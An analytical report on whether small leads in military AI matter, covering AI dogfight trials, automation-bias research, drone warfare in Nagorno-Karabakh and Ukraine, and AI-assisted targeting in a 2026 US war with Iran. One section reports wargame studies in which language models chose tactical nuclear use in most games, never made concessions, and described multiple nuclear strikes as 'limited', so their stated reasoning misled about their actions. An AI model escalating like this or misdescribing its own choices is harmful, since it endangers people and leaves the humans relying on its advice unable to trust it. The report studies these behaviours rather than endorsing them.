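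CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven has since helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, so the system clearly works outside exercises. But the comparison of 20 against 2,000 is between an army that has such a system and one that had nothing like it, so it doesn't indicate what an army would lose by using last year's version.

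### AI pilots

Air combat trials, unlike planning trials, test the software against an opponent. In August 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams entered AI pilots in simulated dogfights between F-16s. The program from Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin's by 16 fights to four in the final. It then beat an experienced Air Force pilot five to nothing. The simulator gave the program perfect information about the other aircraft's position, and the program made head-on gun attacks that safety rules forbid in training. The pilot changed his tactics and lasted longer in the fifth fight.

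The result against Lockheed Martin supports the claim about small leads better than anything from Nellis. Both teams had prepared for the same contest in the same simulator, yet Heron's program won four fights out of five. When a contest is made up of many exchanges, a small edge in each can become a large edge overall. In tennis, a player who wins 55 per cent of the points wins about 62 per cent of the games and 81 per cent of the sets. Nobody knows how much better Heron's program was by any other measure, but a slightly better AI pilot could plausibly win most of its duels.

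DARPA and the Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. AI first flew it in December 2022 and flew it in dogfights against a human-piloted F-16 in September 2023. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A but did not have to take over during the dogfights. DARPA has not published who won. Over 21 flights, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, which suggests that moving from a simulator to a real aircraft takes a lot of work.

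In May and June 2025 the German company Helsing tested its AI pilot in a Swedish Gripen fighter, including against another Gripen. The AI practised combat beyond visual range, which is closer than dogfighting to how modern fighter pilots expect to fight. At that distance a lot depends on which side has the better radar and missiles and on what other aircraft can detect, so a better AI pilot would probably have less of an advantage than in a dogfight.

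### When people rely on the software

An officer who receives a plan from software has to decide whether to trust it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied this decision in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Some then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

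People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little about it tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public and no lives were at stake, so trained officers might behave differently. Still, the result suggests that an army could face a dangerous period soon after adoption, when its staff have used the software enough to trust it but not enough to recognise its mistakes.

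Something like this may already have happened at Nellis. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen told Henley that she began the September trial as a sceptic, but came to trust the AI more because some of its proposals were "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. Using the tool this way is sensible as long as the user can find the other 20 per cent. A tired officer who has come to trust the software could easily miss an error such as a sensor unsuited to the weather.

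### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of imaginary rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. The wins in the table exclude games between copies of the same model.

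| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% of games | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% of games | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the game's random accidents escalated an already extreme choice. No model made a concession, although eight of the available actions were concessions, including complete surrender. The most peaceful action any model took was to return to the starting position.

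*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found far less nuclear use. Researchers from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. They chose to use them in fewer than 2 per cent.

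Part of the difference comes from counting games instead of answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If the turns were independent, a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use per turn would add up to about 27 per cent over a game of that length. That is well below 64 per cent, so the rest must come from other differences, such as a game with a winner and an opponent who also escalates. Neither study can show how likely a real adviser based on these models would be to recommend a nuclear strike.

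The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model chose both nuclear and non-nuclear options. A staff that asks only once could therefore mistake a chance answer for a consistent recommendation. Models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 per cent), though this may reflect the countries' different nuclear doctrines rather than bias.

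Studies comparing models with people have had mixed results. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with people in four crisis simulations. Their choices were similar at first but diverged in later rounds, while the models' explanations emphasized stability and cooperation throughout. Such language does not reliably indicate what a model will do. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 described a campaign of multiple nuclear strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited".

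Payne's most useful result on whether the better model wins is that Claude won all three games against GPT-5.2 without a deadline and lost all three with one. In one of the losses, Claude was well ahead near the end, and its written assessment described GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weak resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated and won. Three games of each kind is a small sample, and the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, but the reversal shows that a model can be better in one kind of crisis and worse in another. All these models are now outdated, and newer ones may behave differently.

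### Exercises with human players

RAND runs its "Day After AGI" exercises to study how people would react to a sudden change in AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. RAND explains that players act as the US president's most senior security advisers and must recommend a response to a crisis. In RAND's newsletter, Girven lists one scenario, Cyber Surprise, in which China gains a sudden lead in cyber operations.

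*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on another scenario, Two Moonshots, in which players who thought that the first country to move would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response. This fits Fearon's account of preventive war. The players had no way to find out whether the advantage was real, and a government in the first days of such a crisis would not have one either.

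Wargames about Taiwan could test a small lag more directly. For *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), CSIS played a Chinese invasion 24 times, changing assumptions such as whether Japan would take part. A similar wargame could give one side targeting software that is seven months older and keep everything else the same. A search found no Taiwan wargames that vary AI capability in this way. As with Lanchester's equations, the designers would have to assume how large the software's effect is.

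*Red Kraken*, from the think tank CSIS, is based on a Taiwan crisis exercise it held with members of the US House of Representatives in July 2026. An AI agent played the Chinese cyber attacker and moved on to undefended targets when others were protected. The exercise therefore included an enemy that adapted, which the Nellis accounts do not describe, but it did not compare a stronger agent with a weaker one.

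### From a trial to an enemy who adapts

The speed measured at Nellis should carry over best to problems where a few minutes matter and the facts are clear, such as finding new runways for aircraft already in the air. It matters less when other steps cause most of the delay. American planners prepare daily air missions on a 72-hour cycle, and saving 18 minutes would shorten that by about 0.4 per cent. CSET thinks AI could let the armed forces rethink the whole cycle, but first they would have to collect data that units now keep in PowerPoint slides and their own spreadsheets.

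A plan's quality depends on information that an enemy can falsify. Suppose a plan relies on the positions of four enemy radars, and decoys or recent moves make each position wrong one time in five. All four are right only 41 per cent of the time. If the Nellis scores otherwise held, about 40 per cent of the AI's plans would work and about 20 per cent of the human ones. The AI's plans would still work twice as often, but its lead would shrink from 49 percentage points to 20. It would shrink further if experienced officers noticed that some of the radar positions looked wrong.

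An enemy can also look for weaknesses in the software itself. One with a similar model can give it the same problem and prepare for the plans it ranks highest. Having 300 proposals helps here, even if nobody reads them all, because a commander can sometimes choose a lower-ranked plan and lose little if most of the plans are good.

Richards and Arrington expect AI to allow smaller headquarters that can spread out and are harder to detect, but they warn that cutting too many people leaves nobody to take over when a network fails or an officer is lost. If five people are killed or cut off, a cell of 20 loses 25 per cent of its staff, compared with 0.25 per cent for a staff of 2,000.

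How fast developers can repair the software may matter more than how well it scored in a trial. During Scarlet Dragon, soldiers noticed that an algorithm was getting worse as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. The corps normally released new versions every 90 days. An enemy would deliberately try to fool the software. If the enemy found a new form of camouflage every 30 days and each repair took 90, the software would always be at least two forms behind. A rival whose model was seven months older but could be repaired in a week would have software that recognised the current camouflage for most of the war.

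## Field evidence on territory: Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine

In the autumn of 2020 Azerbaijan attacked the Armenian forces that held Nagorno-Karabakh, a region inside Azerbaijan's recognised borders, and took much of the territory in 44 days. Azerbaijan had far better drones, and the Armenians had no time to catch up. Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and both sides in that war have had years to copy each other.

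### Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020

Azerbaijan relied on two foreign drone models. The Turkish Bayraktar TB2 carries small guided bombs and can fly for about a day. The Israeli Harop is a loitering munition, which circles until it has a target and then dives into it. Stijn Mitzer, a Dutch analyst who counted only losses visible in photographs and videos, had found 185 lost Armenian tanks, 182 artillery pieces and 26 air-defence missile systems by the ceasefire. For Azerbaijan, he had found 22 lost tanks and 25 lost drones. Azerbaijan's drones filmed the targets they hit, so the count probably misses more of Azerbaijan's losses than of Armenia's.

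The two sides' death tolls were much closer than their tank losses. Azerbaijan reported about 2,900 soldiers killed and Armenia about 3,800, a ratio of 1.3 to one, compared with eight to one for tanks. Azerbaijani infantry evidently still had to fight hard for the ground.

Drones are only one explanation for Azerbaijan's victory. The country has more than three times Armenia's population, and its oil revenue had let it spend several times as much on its armed forces for a decade. It had also trained with Turkish forces that summer. Most Armenian air defences were Soviet designs meant for fast jets, and Azerbaijan flew old biplanes without pilots over the front to draw fire that revealed the launchers' positions. Andrea Gilli, Mauro Gilli and three colleagues argued in *International Security* in 2022 that drones were effective in this war mainly because the defences against them were poor.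 Biddle made a similar argument about the 1991 Gulf War.

The last important battle was for Shusha, a hilltop town above the regional capital. Azerbaijani infantry climbed to it through forest in early November and took it in weather that limited the use of drones. Drones had already destroyed much of the artillery that might have stopped the climb, so they probably mattered there too. Armenia accepted a ceasefire within days of losing the town. Azerbaijan took the rest of the region in a one-day attack in 2023.

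AI had very little to do with this. Crews watched the TB2's video and chose what to bomb, while the Harop either homed in on radar signals or had an operator steering it. The war is good evidence that an army without modern drones or any means of shooting them down can lose territory quickly, but it is almost no evidence about the effect of being a few months behind in software.

### Jamming and terminal guidance

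The most common attack drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers by watching live video from its camera. A jammer transmits radio noise on the frequencies that carry the pilot's commands or the video. The noise gets stronger as the drone approaches the jammer, so the link tends to fail just before impact. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres. Hills and buildings can also block the signal when a drone descends behind them.

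With terminal guidance, the pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a truck on the screen and marks it before the drone enters the jammed zone. One algorithm then follows the truck from frame to frame and another flies the drone towards it. Velhan reports in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* that TFL-1, a Ukrainian module, can do this for the last 400 to 500 metres. A drone flying at 20 metres a second would cross a 300-metre jammed zone in 15 seconds, so the software has to work alone only briefly.

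Simple tracking software follows a patch of pixels and can lose a truck when it drives into shadow. Better software recognises the truck itself. The pilot chooses the target in both cases. Even in December 2024, when Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, soldiers steered the machines remotely.

### The source of the 70–80 per cent hit rate

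The usual estimate is that AI raises the share of drones in Ukraine that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. It comes from the same CSIS study, published in March 2025 by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. Bondar interviewed dozens of soldiers, officials and manufacturers, and several of them agreed with the figures. These are estimates by people who use or sell the technology, and nobody had compared similar crews attacking similar targets with and without it. Breaking Defense (2025) repeated the figures on the day of publication without that qualification.

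The 80 per cent figure first appeared as a prediction. In July 2024, Reuters' *Ukraine rushes to create AI-enabled war drones* quoted Max Makarchuk, the AI lead at Brave1, a government body that supports military start-ups. He expected AI-operated drones to reach hit rates of around 80 per cent. The Christian Science Monitor was still reporting this as a prediction that autumn. Bondar's interviewees may have arrived at nearly the same number from experience, or they may have repeated one that was widely known in the industry.

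The hit rate without the software also depends on the pilot. Makarchuk said that most units hit their targets 30–50 per cent of the time and new pilots as little as 10 per cent, and the operators Bondar interviewed gave similar figures. Software with a 75 per cent hit rate would make a pilot who hits 15 per cent of the time five times as effective, but one who hits 40 per cent only about twice as effective. The study's claim that strikes become "three to four times more likely to succeed" also doesn't match its own ranges, which imply an improvement of 3.5 to eight times. And a hit may only damage the target, because the software can guide a drone to a tank without finding the tank's weakest point.

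The newer figures have the same weakness. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes TFL-1, cited preliminary results from one brigade in which the hit rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent, according to The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*. Bondar told the same newspaper that she suspected marketing was behind much of the talk about AI drones. Russian technicians, a more disinterested source, examined captured Bumblebees, AI-guided drones funded by Eric Schmidt, and warned that the technology "will demonstrate its effectiveness". Terminal guidance probably helps a lot, but nobody has shown whether it makes a typical crew twice or five times as effective.

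### How many drones have it

In 2024 Ukraine built nearly two million drones and started buying 10,000 with AI features, or about 0.5 per cent of the total. The share has grown since. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, says AI targeting came into large-scale use on first-person-view (FPV) drones in 2025, and The Kyiv Independent calls it "fairly standard issue".

Delivery figures suggest a smaller share. One maker, NORDA Dynamics, had reportedly delivered more than 50,000 modules by early 2026. At Ukraine's rate of about 9,000 drones a day, those modules would equip 1.5 per cent of a year's supply. If ten companies each delivered that many in one year, the share would be 15 per cent. The data are too thin for a precise estimate, but it seems reasonable that between a few per cent and a fifth of FPVs had such modules in early 2026.

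At that scale, guidance raises a force's average hit rate by less than it raises the hit rate of the guided drones. If guided drones hit 75 per cent of the time and the others 15 per cent, a force in which 15 per cent of drones are guided hits 24 per cent of the time overall.

### How long each advantage lasted

Jamming became widespread in 2023, according to a timeline by Euromaidan Press. Russia responded in 2024 by connecting drones to their pilots with a thin fibre-optic cable that unwinds in flight. Jamming doesn't affect the cable, but the cable adds weight and can snag or break.

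Russia used many of these drones in its Kursk region, which Ukraine had invaded in August 2024. They helped make the Ukrainian position unsustainable over seven months, according to the Atlantic Council, and Ukraine lost 25 per cent more vehicles there than Russia. Ukrainian companies were testing their own fibre-optic drones by the end of 2024, and Ukrainian units used them widely during 2025. By April 2026 Ukraine was ahead, with 32 per cent of its drones on cables against Russia's 24 per cent, if the unsourced figures in StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Attack Drones Outclass Russian Models* (2026) are right. The Russian advantage therefore lasted between six months and a year.

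Russia also adopted onboard machine vision early. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, found that the Lancet-3, a Russian loitering munition, had it from the second half of 2023. ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that Ukraine announced an equivalent months later, in February 2024. But Ukraine needed about another year to put such software on large numbers of FPV drones, and some soldiers still called it "raw" and preferred drones controlled by fibre-optic cable.

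The same competition has moved to air defence. Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with Shahed-type drones, and Ukraine increasingly tries to stop them with small interceptor drones instead of expensive missiles. In June 2026 Ukraine's defence minister announced that an interceptor had shot down a Shahed-type drone with 95 per cent of the process from launch to impact automated (Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026)).

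Russia switched to faster, jet-powered drones, and Ukraine's prime minister warned that it could launch 6,500 of them in November (Myronyshena, 2026, *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*). On 6 December Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said that his forces were shooting down 80 per cent, but called the other 20 per cent "a bloody awful situation" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). At that rate, about 1,300 would get through if Russia launched 6,500 in a month. Russia had also struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that used autonomous guidance, a technology it had been developing since 2023 (Kryzhanivska, 2026, *Ukraine Drone Brief*).

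Some advantages came from organisation. In August 2024 Russia's defence ministry created Rubikon, a centre that brings drone crews, trainers and developers together. Its crews attacked the roads that supplied Ukrainian troops in Kursk, then moved to eastern Ukraine, where they also hunted Ukrainian drone pilots. An experienced pilot is much harder to replace than a drone. ISW's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* describes Russian forces attacking the same kinds of target near Kostyantynivka in early 2026, partly with "sleeper" drones that wait beside a road for a vehicle.

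Russia has also copied Ukraine by setting up a separate drone force. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia planned to expand its drone units from 80,000 to 165,000 soldiers during 2026 (Forces News, 2026).

### The Lancet and the value of constraint

Russia's Lancet drone is the main example in *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026), published by the US Army War College. Ruzic argues that sanctions and shortages pushed Russia to build weapons cheaply, field them before they were perfect and improve them using results from combat. When operators report a problem, the manufacturer responds within weeks. Western armed forces have more money and better technology, but usually take five to ten years to bring a weapon into service. Ruzic warns that the United States could lose a future war because its institutions adapt too slowly, even if it has the best algorithms.

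Open-source trackers recorded about 2,800 Lancet strikes by mid-2024. Each Lancet costs $30,000 to $35,000, and many of the guns and air-defence launchers it attacks cost millions. Russia claimed that 77.7 per cent hit their targets, which would make the cost per hit about $39,000 to $45,000. But the record relies heavily on videos from Russian units and their supporters, who have little reason to publish misses. The strikes also include attacks by Lancets without machine vision, so the hit rate doesn't measure what AI added.

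Ruzic shows that a country under sanctions can adapt quickly, but the evidence that scarcity causes the speed is weaker. He considers China well placed to combine speed with plentiful resources, and he concedes that scarcity can also reduce a force's capability. Russia's Lancet drone used smuggled Nvidia processors. Ukraine, which he calls the world's fastest-adapting military AI system, had foreign money and equipment as well as desperate need. The threat of defeat and close contact between engineers and soldiers may explain fast adaptation better than scarcity does. His argument supports faster adoption but gives little reason to worry about a model that is seven months older.

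### Strikes, losses and ground

According to figures cited by Ferguson, Ukraine counted more than 800,000 successful drone strikes in 2025, about 67,000 a month, and 180,000 targets hit in May 2026. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in September that drones accounted for over 95 per cent of strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). These are Ukrainian claims, and Ukraine rewards units for strikes they can document, which encourages them to record as many as possible.

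The table compares Russian losses, as Ukraine counts them, with changes in territory, as ISW maps them.

| Period | Net Russian gain, by ISW's mapping | Russian losses, by Ukraine's count |
|---|---|---|
| Average month in 2025 | about 470 km² | about 35,000 |
| November 2025 | about 700 km² | about 31,000 |
| October 2026 | −27 km² | more than 54,000 |
| November 2026 | just under 20 km² | 68,104 |

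The territorial figures for 2025 come from an AFP analysis reported in The Moscow Times' *Russian Army Makes Biggest Territorial Gains in 2025* (2026). The analysis counted some land that only Russia claimed to hold. The territorial figures for October come from The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses* (2026). EconoTimes' *Ukraine Estimates Record 68,104 Russian Personnel Losses in November* (2026) notes that Ukraine's loss figures may include wounded soldiers and others removed from combat, and that its bulletins don't give the number of deaths.

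By these numbers, Russia lost about 75 soldiers for each square kilometre it gained in 2025 and about 3,400 in November 2026. The second figure exaggerates the change because dividing by a net gain close to zero inflates the ratio. *Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) reports that Russian troops seized or consolidated nearly 197 km² that month while losing ground elsewhere. Dividing by that area instead gives about 350 soldiers lost per square kilometre, still several times the 2025 rate.

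Independent maps differ for recent months. Black Bird Group, a Finnish organisation, found that Russia lost a net 88 km² in November and 257 km² over three months (Костенко, 2026, *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій*). Its figures differ from ISW's partly because the two organisations judge differently who controls land that small groups of soldiers can enter but not hold.

The two governments disagree far more. Drapatyi says Russia took about 1,700 km² in 2026, while Russia claims 6,500 km² (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia took about 1,700 km² of Ukraine in 2026*). Drapatyi's figure would mean the Russian advance slowed to a third of its 2025 pace, while Russia's would mean it accelerated. ISW and Black Bird both indicate that the advance had slowed sharply by the autumn.

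### Whether the drones came first

In Kursk, Russia had a drone advantage before Ukrainian forces withdrew in March 2025, having introduced fibre-optic drones months earlier. But Russia had also gathered a much larger force, including thousands of North Korean soldiers, and the Ukrainians depended on very few supply roads. Drones were probably one necessary part of Russia's success.

Drones also helped Russian troops advance at Pokrovsk, though much more slowly. In July 2025 they were hitting two or three Ukrainian vehicles a day on a highway near the city, according to a soldier quoted in ISW's *Russian Drone Innovations Are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction*. Russian troops entered Pokrovsk by the end of that month, but then advanced only 0.12 kilometres a day and had consolidated control of just 66 per cent of the city by late November (ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign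 Assessment, November 26, 2025*).

The strongest evidence from Ukraine comes from its medium-range drones, which use AI guidance to hit supply convoys 30 to 200 kilometres behind the front. RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, thinks these drones began to shift the initiative to Ukraine after late 2025. Axe dates their relentless attacks on convoys to the spring of 2026. Russia lost ground on net about half a year later, in September and October, which is roughly the delay one would expect if an army slowly ran short of fuel, ammunition and replacements.

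But the Russian advance had already slowed before those attacks became common. Russia gained about 275 km² in the four weeks to 27 January and 130 km² in the next four, according to ISW data in Russia Matters' *The Russia-Ukraine War Report Card, Feb. 25, 2026* (2026). Winter weather may explain some of the slowdown. In early February SpaceX also cut off Russian units that had been using its Starlink satellite internet without permission, which disrupted their communications while Ukraine was counterattacking.

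The spread of AI guidance on FPVs fits even less well, because it happened in 2025, when Russia took more ground than in the previous two years combined. Ukraine might have lost still more without the software, but a better hit rate didn't stop the advance. Russia's best month was November 2025, when fog kept many Ukrainian drones from seeing the troops below. That suggests the drones were holding back the advance on clear days, whether or not they had AI.

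### Compounding or copying

Ukraine could plausibly turn an early lead into a larger one. Its drones record video, engineers use the video to train better software, and the improved drones record more video. The video archive held 228 years of footage in 2024, and David Hambling, a drone writer quoted by Forces News, says Russia has nothing like Ukraine's cloud storage. Ukrainian companies also encrypt their software, because an enemy that captures a drone can copy its hardware within weeks.

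But more footage doesn't always help, because most of it comes from cheap analogue cameras. Bondar says models trained on it can distinguish a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one. Much of the software is also based on open-source programs that Russia can download.

Ukraine's lead over Russia does not seem to be growing, although nobody has published a consistent measure of the gap. Russia keeps responding effectively. In 2026 its guided bombs became significantly more accurate despite Ukrainian jamming, according to Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026). StrategyPage's *Record Ukrainian Drone Attacks In June* says Russian imitations are always "a few months or more behind", which suggests that Ukraine has to keep renewing its lead.

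Greater production could also explain much of the rise in Ukrainian strikes. Ferguson cites President Zelensky's forecast of ten million drones in 2026, five times as many as in 2024. In 2025 Ukraine reported roughly one successful strike for every four drones it used. Its 180,000 hits in May 2026 work out to one hit for every 4.6 drones if it used them at a rate of ten million a year, but one for every 2.6 if it used 15,000 a day, the middle of Ferguson's range. The public figures are too rough to show whether the average drone became more effective.

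Even if a lead doesn't grow, its effect can grow when the enemy can't replace its losses. By Ferguson's figures, Russia was losing 35,000 soldiers a month in the spring and recruiting about 29,000. Under Lanchester's square law, the shrinking side then falls further behind. The shortage may not last, because some of the wounded return to duty and Russia could order another mobilisation.

So far the result is closer to a stalemate with heavy losses. Jomini of the West (2026), in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, judges it very likely that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas has run out of strength, but found no Ukrainian territorial gains in the last week of November. Russia held about 19 per cent of Ukraine in October 2025, according to Russia Matters' *The Russia-Ukraine War Report Card, Nov. 5, 2025* (2025). That is roughly 115,000 km², and at the pace Black Bird measured from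 September to November 2026, Ukraine would need more than a century to retake it.

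## Field evidence from a large AI gap: the 2026 war with Iran

Russia and Ukraine copied each other's technology within months, so neither held a large lead for long. The United States had a much larger lead over Iran. In 2026 American forces used the Maven Smart System and a frontier model to choose targets. Iran reportedly relied on free satellite pictures that MizarVision, a Shanghai company, had annotated with AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. If a lead in military AI decides wars, the effect should be easy to see in this one.

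### From February to December

The United States and Israel attacked Iran early on 28 February and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the opening hours. His son Mojtaba quickly succeeded him. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American forces and the Gulf states, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which tankers leave the Persian Gulf.

Just Security's *Clausewitz on Operation Epic Fury* describes three failed attempts to end the war. Iran rejected a ceasefire proposal in March. A ceasefire in April halted the main fighting but left the strait contested. The two governments signed a memorandum of understanding in mid-June, but about three weeks later Iran began attacking merchant ships again. On 10 July President Trump wrote to Congress that American operations had resumed, calling the new strikes "defensive" and "limited", according to Small Wars Journal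 (2026). The United States then blockaded Iranian ports, and Iran attacked Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Jordan and Qatar.

In late November the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring, and talks had stalled (ABC News, *Iran live updates*, 2026). On 3 December, International Business Times' *Iran Has Stepped Up Attacks in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported that American warplanes were bombing missile sites along the strait. The next day, Iran's top security official said Iran's seven conditions for reopening the strait were non-negotiable, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

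The strait is still partly open, however. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, says that in recent months it has guided more than 4,000 commercial ships carrying 2 billion barrels of crude out of the Gulf. About 20 million barrels of oil and fuel a day passed through before the war, so this is at least three months' normal traffic. Iran can make the passage dangerous and expensive, and ships now need an escort that they didn't need before the war, but Iran can't stop them all.

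### What Maven and Claude did

In Iran, Maven drew on radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications, as Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. For each target, it identified the unit best placed to strike and proposed a route and weapons. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said commanders previously needed eight or nine systems for this work.

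Anthropic's Claude had been part of Maven since late 2024, and the Pentagon was still using it when the war began, despite its dispute with the company. Claude put intelligence reports into plain language for officers, according to Vision of Humanity. Commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. After a strike, the system could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

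An officer reviewed each recommendation and either authorised the strike or passed it on for further approval. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a statement quoted by CSET that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". People also decided what the war was for and which kinds of target were worth attacking.

Cooper said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, cites the head of Air Force special operations as saying that AI had cut the time needed to get intelligence about threats to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A jet flying at 800 kilometres an hour covers about 270 kilometres in 20 minutes, so a warning that slow could arrive after the aircraft had passed the danger.

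These accounts come from commanders who support the system. In March, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) found it unclear exactly how, and how much, American forces were using Maven in Iran. Nobody has since published a record showing which targets the software found and which ones analysts already knew about.

### How much AI added to the tempo

The table shows how many targets American forces hit, with most figures coming from Central Command. Israel struck more than 750 other targets on the first day alone.

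| Time since the war began | Total American targets | Daily average since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | over 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 days | over 2,000 | about 330 |
| 13 days | about 6,000 | about 440 |
| 29 days | over 11,000 | about 310 |
| 38 days | over 13,000 | about 220 |

Sources differ on when the total reached 13,000. O'Connor's Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) puts it at the one-month mark, but CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) for 28 March gives just over 11,000. The confusion may come from a 1 April report that listed 12,300 targets and 13,000 combat flights, according to Kurdistan24's *12,300 Targets Struck, 13,000 Combat Flights in One Month of Iran Campaign*.

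*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, calls the first-day tempo "unachievable by humans alone". It was nearly seven times that of the first day of the 1991 Gulf War, when American-led forces struck about 150 targets. But most of the increase probably came from better bombs. In both 1991 and 2003 the United States flew roughly 1,300 offensive sorties on the first day of serious fighting, according to figures from The Economist in Hvylya's *Twice the air power of shock and awe*. Fewer than one in ten of the bombs and missiles that aircraft used in 1991 were guided, so destroying one target took many flights. By 2026 a single aircraft could hit several targets.

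The increase is much smaller when compared with 2003, when most bombs were already guided. Five days into the war, Hegseth said the campaign had delivered "twice the air power of shock and awe", the bombing that opened the invasion of Iraq. That advantage may not have lasted. The US Air Force counted nearly 20,000 aim points hit in about a month in 2003, or more than 600 a day, while the average in Iran was about 340 targets a day. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because one target can contain several aim points and most of the strikes in 2003 supported ground troops. Still, they give reason to doubt that AI greatly raised the pace American forces could sustain.

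Maven already included Claude when American forces fought the Houthis in Yemen in 2025. In that campaign, they hit a little over 1,000 targets in 52 days, fewer than 20 a day, according to Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026). With much the same software, they hit as many in Iran in one day. The number of available aircraft and their orders therefore have a very large effect on the tempo of strikes.

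Central Command had also compiled the target list for the first day long before the war. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* suggests that the pace later settled at 300 to 500 targets a day because aircraft needed maintenance, crews needed rest and new targets took time to identify and check. AI could speed up identifying and checking targets, but crews would still need rest.

AI probably helped most with targets that moved or appeared during the campaign. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were "dynamic" ones that American forces engaged in real time, according to Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026). A mobile launcher can drive away within minutes, so a shorter kill chain could determine whether a strike hits it. Nobody has estimated how many of the 4,000 would have escaped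 without Maven.

Israel's experience suggests that AI can keep a target list from running out. Airwars cites a report that before October 2023 the Israeli air force ran out of valuable targets at 100 to 200 strikes a day, and that an AI system called Habsora later let it sustain a much faster pace. But a longer list isn't necessarily a better one. O'Connor cites Axios' sources as saying that by July Cooper was telling Washington that the Iranian list "had been mostly exhausted". Iran could still attack ships then, so American forces evidently had not found the weapons that mattered most for the strait, could not destroy them or could not stop Iran from replacing them.

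### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children, while Klare reports more than 170 dead. The building had once belonged to the military base next door. According to a preliminary Central Command assessment, American intelligence maps did not show that it had long since become a school. Officials confirmed American involvement to several news organisations, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

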